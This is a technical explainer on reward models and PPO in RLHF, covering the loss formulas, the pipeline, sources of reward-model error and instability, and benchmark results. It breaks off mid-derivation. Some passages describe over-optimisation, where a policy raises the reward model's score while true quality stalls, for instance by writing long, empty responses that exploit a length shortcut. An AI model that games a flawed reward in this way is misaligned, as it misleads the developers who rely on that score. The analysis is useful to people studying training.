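# Reward models and instability in PPO training of language models

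## How do human comparisons become a training signal in the PPO pipeline?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and these probabilities together determine the probability of any full response to a prompt. Developers use RLHF when they cannot write a formula for a good response but can ask people which of two responses is better. In classic RLHF, a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a single score. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

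The reward model's score estimates the true reward, which is the quality the score is meant to measure. Nobody observes the true reward directly, so any error in the reward model becomes part of what PPO maximises. PPO also has failure modes that would exist even with a perfect score. Telling these two kinds of problem apart requires some knowledge of how the pipeline works.

The pipeline took shape over about five years. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) fitted a reward model to people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, and used it to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They used two older algorithms; PPO came out a month later. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) applied the method to text, using PPO and a 774-million-parameter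 version of GPT-2. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) then trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) extended the method to general instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

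### Three stages

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT, some of which the contractors also wrote), and the language model learns to predict those responses token by token. One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy, which PPO updates, and another stays fixed as the reference policy.

In the second stage, labellers compare responses to the same prompt, and the reward model trains on their choices. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this stage and had labellers rank four to nine responses to each, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same response appeared in several pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in a single training example prevented the overfitting.

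The third stage is PPO. It needs prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) but no new human labels, because the reward model scores the policy's responses. Developers use a reward model to save this human effort. Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million responses in a typical PPO run, while their largest summarisation experiments used 60,000 human labels. Developers can repeat the second and third stages with comparisons of the newest policy's responses, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons were of responses from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

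### From comparisons to scores

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers replace its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They read that number at the final token of the response.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects these numbers to human choices. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it sets the probability that a person prefers the first at

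$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Christiano and colleagues compare reward scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. If the scores differ by 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

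Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected. Take a pair with a current gap of 1. If the labeller chose the higher-scoring response, the loss is 0.31 and the training step pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.27 (the slope of the loss). If the labeller chose the other one, the loss is 1.31 and the step pulls the scores together with a force of 0.73. So if 73 labellers in 100 prefer the first response and 27 the second, the pushes and pulls cancel, and the gap stays at 1. The size of a gap thus encodes how lopsided the human choices were, at least in principle. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, checked this on reward models for Reddit summaries. Accuracy did rise with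 the score gap, though not in the proportion that the formula requires.

The level of a score, by contrast, has no meaning by itself, because adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no gap and leaves the loss the same. Ouyang and colleagues shift all scores by one constant so that the human-written demonstrations average zero, which fixes the overall level but does not align scores across prompts. Kutalev and Markoff (2024) warn in *Investigating on RLHF methodology* that a score of 1 may mark a very good answer to one request while a score of 100 marks a mediocre answer to another. Because PPO mixes many prompts in each batch, the value model, described below, has to subtract each prompt's own level.

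### What PPO maximises

PPO does not maximise the raw score. Since Ziegler and colleagues, the usual target has been

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ a coefficient that the developer sets. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and the whole deduction is the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It discourages the policy from putting all its probability on one kind of response, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model trained. Ouyang and colleagues also tried adding a term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining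 text well, because PPO alone had made the model worse at some standard language tasks.

For this objective the best possible policy has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues write out:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Because of the exponential, small differences in score produce large differences in probability. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Huang and colleagues used, scoring 0.1 above another response multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{2}$, or about 7. Scoring a full point higher multiplies it by nearly 500 million. The effect is the same whether the higher score reflects better quality or an error in the reward model. Real runs stop short of this optimum. On a test task, Ziegler and colleagues found a clear gap after two million samples, which longer training largely closed.

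### From a score to a change in the policy

Reinforcement learning describes text generation as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. PPO belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods, which change the parameters $\theta$ of the policy in the direction

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\big].$$

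The update makes a token more likely if its advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

The advantage measures how much better a token turned out than the policy's average at that point:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t).$$

Here $Q$ is the expected reward after choosing this token, and $V$ is the expected reward before choosing it. Multiplying by the raw reward instead would give the same answer on average, but individual estimates would vary far more, so training would need many more samples.

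Nobody knows $V$, so another network has to estimate it. This is the value model, or critic. At every token it predicts the reward still to come, and it trains by minimising the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[(V(s_t) - \hat{R}_t)^2\big],$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is the reward that actually followed.

The advantage still has to come from a single sampled response and an imperfect value model. The standard recipe is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

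$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Each $\delta_t$ is the surprise at one token, meaning the reward $R_t$ received there plus the change in the value model's prediction. GAE adds up the surprises from a token onwards and gives later ones less weight. The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models, so $\lambda$ sets the weights. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is the reward that followed minus the prediction, which is right on average but noisy. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is only the immediate surprise, which is much less noisy but carries any error in the value model directly into the update.

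PPO's own contribution is a limit on the size of the step. A plain policy-gradient method uses each batch of samples once. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted several passes over the same batch, and they observed that doing this without a limit often led to destructively large changes. Write $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ for a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO maximises

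$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% doesn't improve the objective further, nor does lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage by more than 20%. If a token's probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum leaves the correction unclipped. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result is 1, the method averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers, so the results show why the clip exists but are weak evidence of how well it protects a language model. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes PPO with the same formula, a learned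 value function and GAE.

The clip compares the policy with its state at the start of the current update, whereas the KL penalty compares it with the reference policy from before the run. A policy can therefore stay within the clip range at every update and, after a thousand updates, still be very far from where it started.

### One response through one update

Suppose the prompt is a Reddit post and the policy samples a summary. To keep the arithmetic short, the summary has four tokens, the last of which marks the end of the text. The reward model scores the whole summary at 4.50, a value that Huang and colleagues logged for one summary. The other numbers here are invented for illustration, with $\beta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$.

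| Token | Log ratio, policy to reference | Reward at this token | Value prediction before it | Surprise $\delta_t$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 3.00 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.01 | 3.20 | −0.39 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.05 | 2.80 | 1.15 | 1.63 |
| 4 (end) | 0.0 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the reward column, the reward model's single score for the whole summary appears at the last token. At every other token, the only reward is that token's share of the KL penalty, $\beta$ times the log ratio. Token 2 earns a small credit because the policy gave it a lower probability than the reference policy did. If the summary had lacked an end marker, Huang and colleagues would have replaced its score with −1, because the reward model is trained to give a meaningful score only at that marker.

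The program then computes the advantages, working backwards from the last token. Token 2 shows the effect of $\lambda$. The value prediction dropped from 3.20 to 2.80 after this token, so its own surprise is negative, and with $\lambda = 0$ the update would make the token less likely. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the good outcome later in the summary outweighs the drop, and the update makes the token more likely. All four tokens have positive advantages, so the whole summary gets credit from a single score, including any words that contributed nothing to that score.

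The policy update follows, usually on several hundred responses at once. On the first pass every ratio $\rho_t$ equals 1, provided that the network computes the same probabilities twice. Huang and colleagues therefore switch off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. Later passes over the same batch change the ratios. If token 3 had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it, the objective stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.12. The probability can still drift higher because all tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens also affect it.

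The value model trains on the same batch. The rewards from token 1 onwards add up to 4.44, but the value model predicted 3.00, so training raises its predictions for similar prompts. Implementations can add the policy and value losses together with a weight, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) does. The program then discards the batch, and the updated policy samples new responses for the next round. Huang and colleagues ran roughly 2,000 rounds, using a million responses in batches of 512.

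### Four networks at once

This procedure keeps four networks in use:

- the policy, which generates responses and trains;
- the value model, which predicts rewards and trains;
- the reference policy, which supplies probabilities for the KL penalty and stays fixed;
- the reward model, which supplies the score and stays fixed during PPO.

Training a network in 16-bit precision with the Adam optimiser is usually estimated to take about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which hold the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's records. Running a network without training it takes only 2 bytes per parameter. If all four networks in the PPO pipeline have 7 billion parameters, the two being trained take about 112 gigabytes each and the two fixed ones 14 each. The total is roughly 250 gigabytes before any intermediate results, a little over twice the 112 needed for supervised fine-tuning of the same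 model. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, ran PPO at this size on machines with eight 80-gigabyte processors each.

Developers have found ways to use less memory and computation. Huang and colleagues moved the reference policy and reward model out of GPU memory for their 6.9-billion-parameter runs. Kutalev and Markoff kept one full model in GPU memory and represented the other three as small sets of add-on weights (LoRA adapters), which let them work with models of up to 29 billion parameters. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even with the 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a starting point for the value model.

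PPO also requires more computation than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on existing text. PPO has to generate its training text one token at a time, run each response through the other three networks, and then make several training passes through two of the four networks. Testing each setting is therefore slow and computationally intensive, and PPO requires testing many settings.

### Three things called instability

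Researchers use the word "instability" for at least three different troubles with this pipeline, and evidence about one often says little about the others.

PPO runs with the same code, data and settings can give different results because the random seed affects sampling and initialisation. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes finished at quite different distances from the reference policy. They left error bars off a comparison of their models because they had no estimate of the randomness between training runs, which they considered the largest source of variance. This instability can be detected only by repeating runs, and repeats are rare because PPO is expensive to run.

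A run can also collapse, meaning that its output becomes degenerate or much worse, abruptly or permanently. Kutalev and Markoff tried a published recipe for stabilising PPO by rescaling the reward model's scores, and their runs still "often diverged suddenly". Rescaling the advantages instead kept training steady for much longer. But once scores stopped rising, the updates stayed as large as before and lost any consistent direction, so the model slowly deteriorated unless someone stopped the run or lowered the learning rate.

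The remaining problem is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. The optimiser works as intended, and the usual training curves look healthy. Zheng and colleagues saw this with a 7-billion-parameter model. The training loss converged smoothly and the reward climbed, but neither human nor GPT-4 evaluations showed a matching improvement in the responses. They call this "pattern collapse", though people use these terms loosely.

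Variation between seeds, collapsed output and high reward for poor text can also occur together. Huang and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter summariser with four seeds. Two of the runs moved very far from the reference policy and reached higher reward even with the KL penalty included, which is the objective PPO maximises. However, a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policy had started running words together without spaces.

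## Where do a reward model's errors come from?

Huang and colleagues trained the summariser that ran words together using a reward model of the same size, 1 billion parameters. Their reward models of that size matched human choices on 63% of held-out comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. They agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, worse than guessing. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions agreed with GPT-3.5 on 73% and 77% of pairs. A reward model can therefore learn from human comparisons and still misjudge many responses.

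Some of these errors begin by chance, for example when an annotator clicks the wrong button, but become systematic reward error once the reward model learns from them. The reward model stays fixed during PPO and gives the same response the same score every time, so any error it learned from that click recurs whenever the policy writes that kind of response. Random reward noise, which is drawn afresh at each scoring and averages to zero, arises only when the scoring itself involves chance, as when a developer samples a verdict from a language model.

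### Annotators who disagree or make mistakes

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. If annotators choose independently and a share $p$ of them prefers the first response, two of them agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An average agreement of 63% then means that even a perfect reward model would predict a single annotator's choice at most about 75% of the time. Part of the gap between a reward model's accuracy and 100% therefore comes from disagreement between annotators.

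Annotation mistakes spread evenly over the data do limited harm, because they shrink every score gap but still leave the better response with the higher score. For example, if 90% of careful annotators would prefer one response, the score gap is 2.20. If annotators record the wrong choice 10% of the time, the observed share falls to 82% and the gap to 1.52.

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases. In one, the user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and a response moves it to 2 PM, which nearly any annotator will catch. In the other, one response gives practical help and the other gives reassurance, and annotators disagree about which is better. If the error rate in the second kind of case is 30%, the same underlying 90% preference appears as 66% in the labels, and the reward gap falls from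 2.20 to 0.66. A reward model trained on both kinds of pair would undervalue qualities that are hard to judge relative to those that are easy to judge.

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on three public datasets of rated responses. They converted the ratings to good or bad labels, flipped some of the training labels with a probability that varied from response to response, and kept the test labels clean. They measured fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average every time. Ordinary training on the flipped labels gave −0.19 on HelpSteer, 0.38 on UltraFeedback and 0.65 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Training that corrected for estimated flip rates gave 0.34, 0.48 and 0.80, so the flips had lowered $R^2$ by at least the difference. A correction that assumed one flip rate for all responses recovered between a quarter and a little over half of that difference.

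Correcting the labels improved the reward model more than enlarging it did. On PKU-SafeRLHF, moving from an 8-billion to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model under ordinary training raised $R^2$ from 0.64 to 0.67, while correcting the labels at 8 billion parameters raised it to 0.78. These experiments used simulated label flips, and labels on single responses instead of comparisons. They support the claim that uneven label noise biases a reward model, but they do not measure how much of this noise real comparison data contains.

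The Reddit summary data offer some evidence that reward models make more errors when labellers are unsure. Labellers recorded their confidence in each choice from 1 to 9. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward models of Huang and colleagues matched human choices on 80% of pairs marked 1 and 77% of pairs marked 9, but only 58 to 59% of those marked 4 or 6. Huang and colleagues read 1 as very low confidence and could not explain the high accuracy there. However, the results include no pairs marked 5, which suggests that the scale ran from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. On that reading, the reward models were least accurate where labellers had only a slight preference.

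### Too few comparisons

Annotators who never slipped would still leave sampling error. Suppose $n$ people compare the same two responses and a fraction $\hat{p}$ prefers the first. The Bradley–Terry estimate of the score gap is $\log\big(\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})\big)$. The fraction $\hat{p}$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true win probability, and the slope of the logarithm at $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$. Multiplying the two gives

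$$\text{SE}(\text{gap}) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

With 100 comparisons and $p = 0.7$, the true gap is 0.85 and the standard error is 0.22. With $p = 0.95$, the gap is 2.94 and the standard error is 0.46. The lopsided pair's gap is harder to estimate because it depends on the few people who dissent. One more dissenter lowers the estimated gap from 2.94 to 2.75 if 5 people in 100 dissented before, but only from 0.85 to 0.80 if 30 did. With ten comparisons of the lopsided pair, there is a 60% chance that nobody dissents, which makes the best-fitting gap infinite.

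At $\beta = 0.05$, an error of 0.22 changes the relative probability of the two responses under the optimal policy by a factor of about 80.

Hardly any dataset has 100 comparisons of one pair, and many have one. The reward model copes by pooling information across pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the score as a weighted sum of features $\phi(x,y)$ that the language model computes from the prompt and response. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model supplies 4,096 of them. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula then becomes a logistic regression on the difference in features between two responses, $d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. If the features stay fixed, the usual large-sample theory of logistic regression gives

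$$\text{SE}(\text{gap}) \approx \sqrt{d^{\top}\Big(\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1} d}\,,$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons. With a single feature and one pair compared $n$ times, this reduces to the simpler formula above.

With 4,096 weights and the 92,858 comparisons that Huang and colleagues used, there are about 23 comparisons per weight. If every pair split 70 to 30, the typical standard error for pairs like those in training would be about 0.46, the same as if 23 people had compared each pair and each gap were estimated from those 23 comparisons alone. This is only a rough guide, because real training updates the whole network and stops early. The formula is more useful for showing where the error is large. The estimated gap between two responses is fairly precise if many training pairs differed in the same ways. If the two responses differ in a way that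 no training pair did, the comparisons do not determine the gap, and it depends on the network's starting weights.

### A formula that does not fit how people choose

More comparisons reduce sampling error, but they don't help if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. The formula gives each response one score, so the preferences between A and B and between B and C determine the preference between A and C. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, each score gap is 0.85, and the formula adds the gaps to predict that 84% prefer A to C. If the real figure is 60%, no set of scores can match all three percentages.

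A more serious difficulty is that comparisons record which response someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 60 annotators in 100 would rate response A at 10 and response B at 9, while the other 40 consider A harmful and would rate it 0 and B 10. The average rating is 6 for A and 9.4 for B, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so training gives A a score 0.41 higher than B's. Wang and colleagues cite the general result that Bradley–Terry training amounts to a Borda count when annotators apply different criteria that the data do not record. This voting rule ranks each option by how often it beats the others, which can differ from the ranking by average benefit.

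It is debatable whether this is an error. A developer who wants the response that wins comparisons most often gets roughly that, but if the developer takes the true reward to be average benefit, the score is wrong and no amount of data will fix it. Wang and colleagues built a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. When they compared it with repeated human annotations, the distribution had more separate peaks where people disagreed more. This suggests that some of the disagreement reflects distinct points of view and not just careless annotation.

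### What comparisons leave undetermined

Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so even unlimited data would determine scores only up to a constant $c(x)$ for each prompt $x$. This constant doesn't affect the reward model's loss or the policy that maximises PPO's intended objective. In that policy, it multiplies the weight of every response to $x$ by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which normalisation removes. An error in the constant therefore does harm only where the value model fails to subtract it.

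These levels account for much of the variation in a reward model's scores. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that, in four open reward models with 8 billion parameters, 45% to 64% of the variation was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. Some of this may reflect real differences in quality, since some prompts are easier to answer well, but comparing responses to the same prompt cannot establish that. In three of the four models, an empty reply tended to score higher on prompts whose responses had higher average scores (correlations of 0.36 to 0.55), so part of the level must come from the prompt alone. The fourth model, ArmoRM, showed no such correlation, possibly because it learned from absolute ratings of responses.

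### Random starting points and data order

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons still differ, because the final layer starts from random weights and the order of the data is usually random. Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four seeds. The table gives means and standard deviations across those seeds on the validation comparisons.

| Reward model size | Accuracy | Mean score | Spread of scores (standard deviation) |
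|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.628 ± 0.002 | 2.114 ± 0.939 | 1.657 ± 0.086 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.669 ± 0.003 | 0.925 ± 2.386 | 1.361 ± 0.206 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.689 ± 0.004 | 4.783 ± 1.545 | 1.912 ± 0.078 |

The accuracy of the 2.8-billion-parameter model hardly changed between seeds, but its mean score varied by more than the typical spread of scores within one model. The loss doesn't fix the mean score, and this variation does little harm because a shift shared by all the scores cancels out. The spread of the model's scores also varied between seeds, by 15%, and this matters more because stretching all the scores by 15% has the same effect on the optimal policy as cutting $\beta$ by about 13%.

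Two reward models can each be right on 67% of pairs but wrong on different ones. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same 50,000 or so comparisons with the same settings. They then used all ten to score the pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response of each pair is known to be better. For each pair, they computed the variance across the ten models of the better response's score and of the gap between the two responses' scores.

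| RewardBench section | Median variance of the score | Median variance of the gap | Mean variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 | 2.37 |
| Chat-hard | 4.53 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

On the 1-to-20 scale, a variance of 4 means the ten models typically differed by about 2 points on the same response. If their errors on two responses to the same prompt were independent, the variance of the gap between their scores would be about twice that of a single score. It was far smaller, so most of the disagreement was in the overall level of the scores, which shifted both responses by similar amounts.

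Disagreement about the gap matters more for training, because a policy update can only move probability between responses to the same prompt. The ten models agreed closely about the gap on reasoning problems and much less on chat. The means are well above the medians, so a minority of pairs produced most of the disagreement.

These figures probably understate the effect of random initialisation. Banerjee and colleagues trained one Gemma network with 2 billion parameters on the comparisons, froze it, and then added ten different final layers to make the ten reward models. Only 20,480 weights differed between them. Ten networks trained separately from start to finish could disagree more. Measuring disagreement also cannot detect mistakes that all ten models share, such as those they learned from the same annotators.

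### Responses unlike the training data

A reward model is most reliable on responses that resemble the ones annotators compared. The Reddit summary data allow a partial test of this, because the training comparisons cover 47 pairings of the models or people that wrote the summaries, while the validation comparisons cover 241. Accuracy varied widely between annotation batches in the validation data, from 0.508 (about chance) to 0.771 for the 1-billion-parameter reward model and from 0.634 to 0.771 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Changing the seed moved most of these figures by only one or two points, so random variation in training does not explain the range. Huang and colleagues found little documentation of how the batches differed, and harder pairs or less careful labelling could also be responsible.

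Unfamiliar subject matter was less of a problem. On summaries of news articles, which the reward models had never trained on, the 6.9-billion-parameter version scored 0.686, nearly the same as on Reddit posts.

A reward model is more likely to make errors when a feature that correlated with quality in its training data stops doing so. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with length and flattery. If annotators tend to prefer longer responses, giving credit for length lowers the training loss, which cannot distinguish whether length makes a response better or merely accompanies quality. The fine-tuned language model already encodes length and style in its features, so a single added layer can easily pick them up. Rewarding length works on the training comparisons but fails on long, empty responses,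 which a policy trained with PPO may learn to write.

RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, tests for such shortcuts by varying style separately from correctness. The better response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, and the worse response has it in hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects results for many reward models. An older 27-billion-parameter model from the AI company Skywork, built on Gemma 2, got 88.9% of the easy pairs right but only 42.1% of the hard ones, so style misled it on most hard pairs. Size alone did not solve the problem, as Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model reached only 56.1% on hard pairs. Newer Skywork models with 8 billion parameters did much better on these pairs. One built on Llama 3.1 scored 86.5%, and a variant trained on 40 million comparisons scored 93.5%.

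A reward model's errors also depend on the network from which its training starts. Skywork's newer reward model, built on Qwen3 and also with 8 billion parameters, scored 70.1% on the same hard pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines open reward models built mainly on Gemma and Llama and traces biases in their values to pretraining, which takes place before annotators compare any responses.

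Newer reward models are also less affected by altered prompts. *Reward Auditor* (2025) modified prompts and responses in the part of RM-Bench made up of safe requests that a model should accept, and measured the change in accuracy. One kind of prompt change lowered the accuracy of three InternLM2 reward models by 27 to 43 percentage points. It lowered the accuracy of Skywork's models by at most 2 points, and most of them lost no accuracy.

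### How accurate are current reward models?

Many developers now measure accuracy with *RewardBench 2*, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues checked most of the answers by program, by hand or with language-model judges, which removes much of the annotator disagreement that lowers accuracy on raw human choices. Scores on this test therefore can't be compared with the 69% that Huang and colleagues measured.

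The best reward model tested was Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, which scored 84.1% overall. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as judge, scored 79.5% overall but 89.8% on mathematics.

A year later, that reward model still had the highest RewardBench 2 score in a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), ahead of a system that scored 82.9% using a 122-billion-parameter language model as judge. It also scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) surpassed it on RewardBench 2 with a scoring method that combines written criteria, a language model's overall judgement and checks that run as code.

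Ordinary reward models are still weak at judging precise instructions. *BiArbiter* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter scoring model, gets 95.6% on off-topic answers but 44.4% on precise instructions. Writing explicit criteria for each prompt helps a good deal. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses this method and gets 81.9% on precise instructions, compared with 64.1% for a Skywork reward model. On safety, however, it gets 72.4%, compared with 96.7% for the Skywork model.

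Most of these figures depend only on which response got the top score, so a reward model can do well even if the size of every gap between scores is wrong. The size of the gaps matters to PPO. An exception is the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, which uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. Skywork's model scored 81.2%. BiArbiter scored 78.8%, down from 87.2% for the frozen network it started from, because training had also widened the gaps between equally good answers.

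## What does a wrong reward do to one policy update?

PPO turns each score into advantages, and these determine which tokens an update makes more likely and by how much. An error in the score can make the update noisier or weaker, or point it in the wrong direction. The effect depends largely on whether the error is random or systematic.

### Random noise averages out

The effect of random reward noise is easiest to calculate for REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method that uses each sampled response once and has no clipping. For a prompt $x$ and $K$ sampled responses, it estimates the gradient of the expected reward as

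$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x,y_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x).$$

Suppose each scoring adds noise $\eta_k$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, drawn independently of the response. Each response then contributes an extra term, $\eta_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$. Because the noise and the response are independent, the average of this product is the product of the two averages, which is zero. The expected gradient therefore stays the same. The noise does add variance, which comes to

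$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2\big]$$

when summed over all parameters. More samples reduce it. Averaging over 512 responses, the batch size Huang and colleagues used, cuts the standard deviation of the noise term by a factor of about 23 compared with a single response.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a more general version, in which noise enters the reward at every step of a task with $H$ steps. The expected gradient is again unaffected, and the added variance is at most

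$$\frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $W^2$ is the expected squared length of the largest single-step gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ in a sampled sequence. They assume that $W^2$ is finite, that the noise draws are independent of each other with mean zero and the same finite variance, and that the noise does not depend on the states and actions it accompanies. They also assume a discount $\gamma$ below 1. At $\gamma = 1$, the usual value for language models, their bound is infinite, but the calculation for a single score per response needs no discount.

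For PPO, the cancellation is exact only at the first gradient step on a batch. After that, clipping removes some terms from the gradient, depending on the sign of the noisy advantage, so positive and negative noise no longer have exactly opposite effects.

Noise also does more damage in long responses. The gradient of a response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and one noisy score multiplies all of them. These token gradients are uncorrelated, so the added variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider this dependence on a single score a main cause of unstable training. They also warn that dividing the score into very fine token-level rewards can amplify the noise.

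A developer who gets rewards by sampling verdicts from a language model can spend a scoring budget on more verdicts per response or on more responses. Averaging four verdicts per response reduces the noise variance as much as scoring four times as many responses once each. Scoring more responses also reduces the ordinary variance from sampling responses, so it is better unless generating them is expensive. Timor and colleagues derive the general rule of minimising the cost of scoring one response multiplied by the noise variance at that cost.

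### A frozen reward model repeats its errors

The argument breaks down for a reward model that stays fixed during PPO, because its error depends on the response. Write the error as a function $b(x,y)$. The expected gradient estimate becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}] = g + \mathbb{E}\big[b(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

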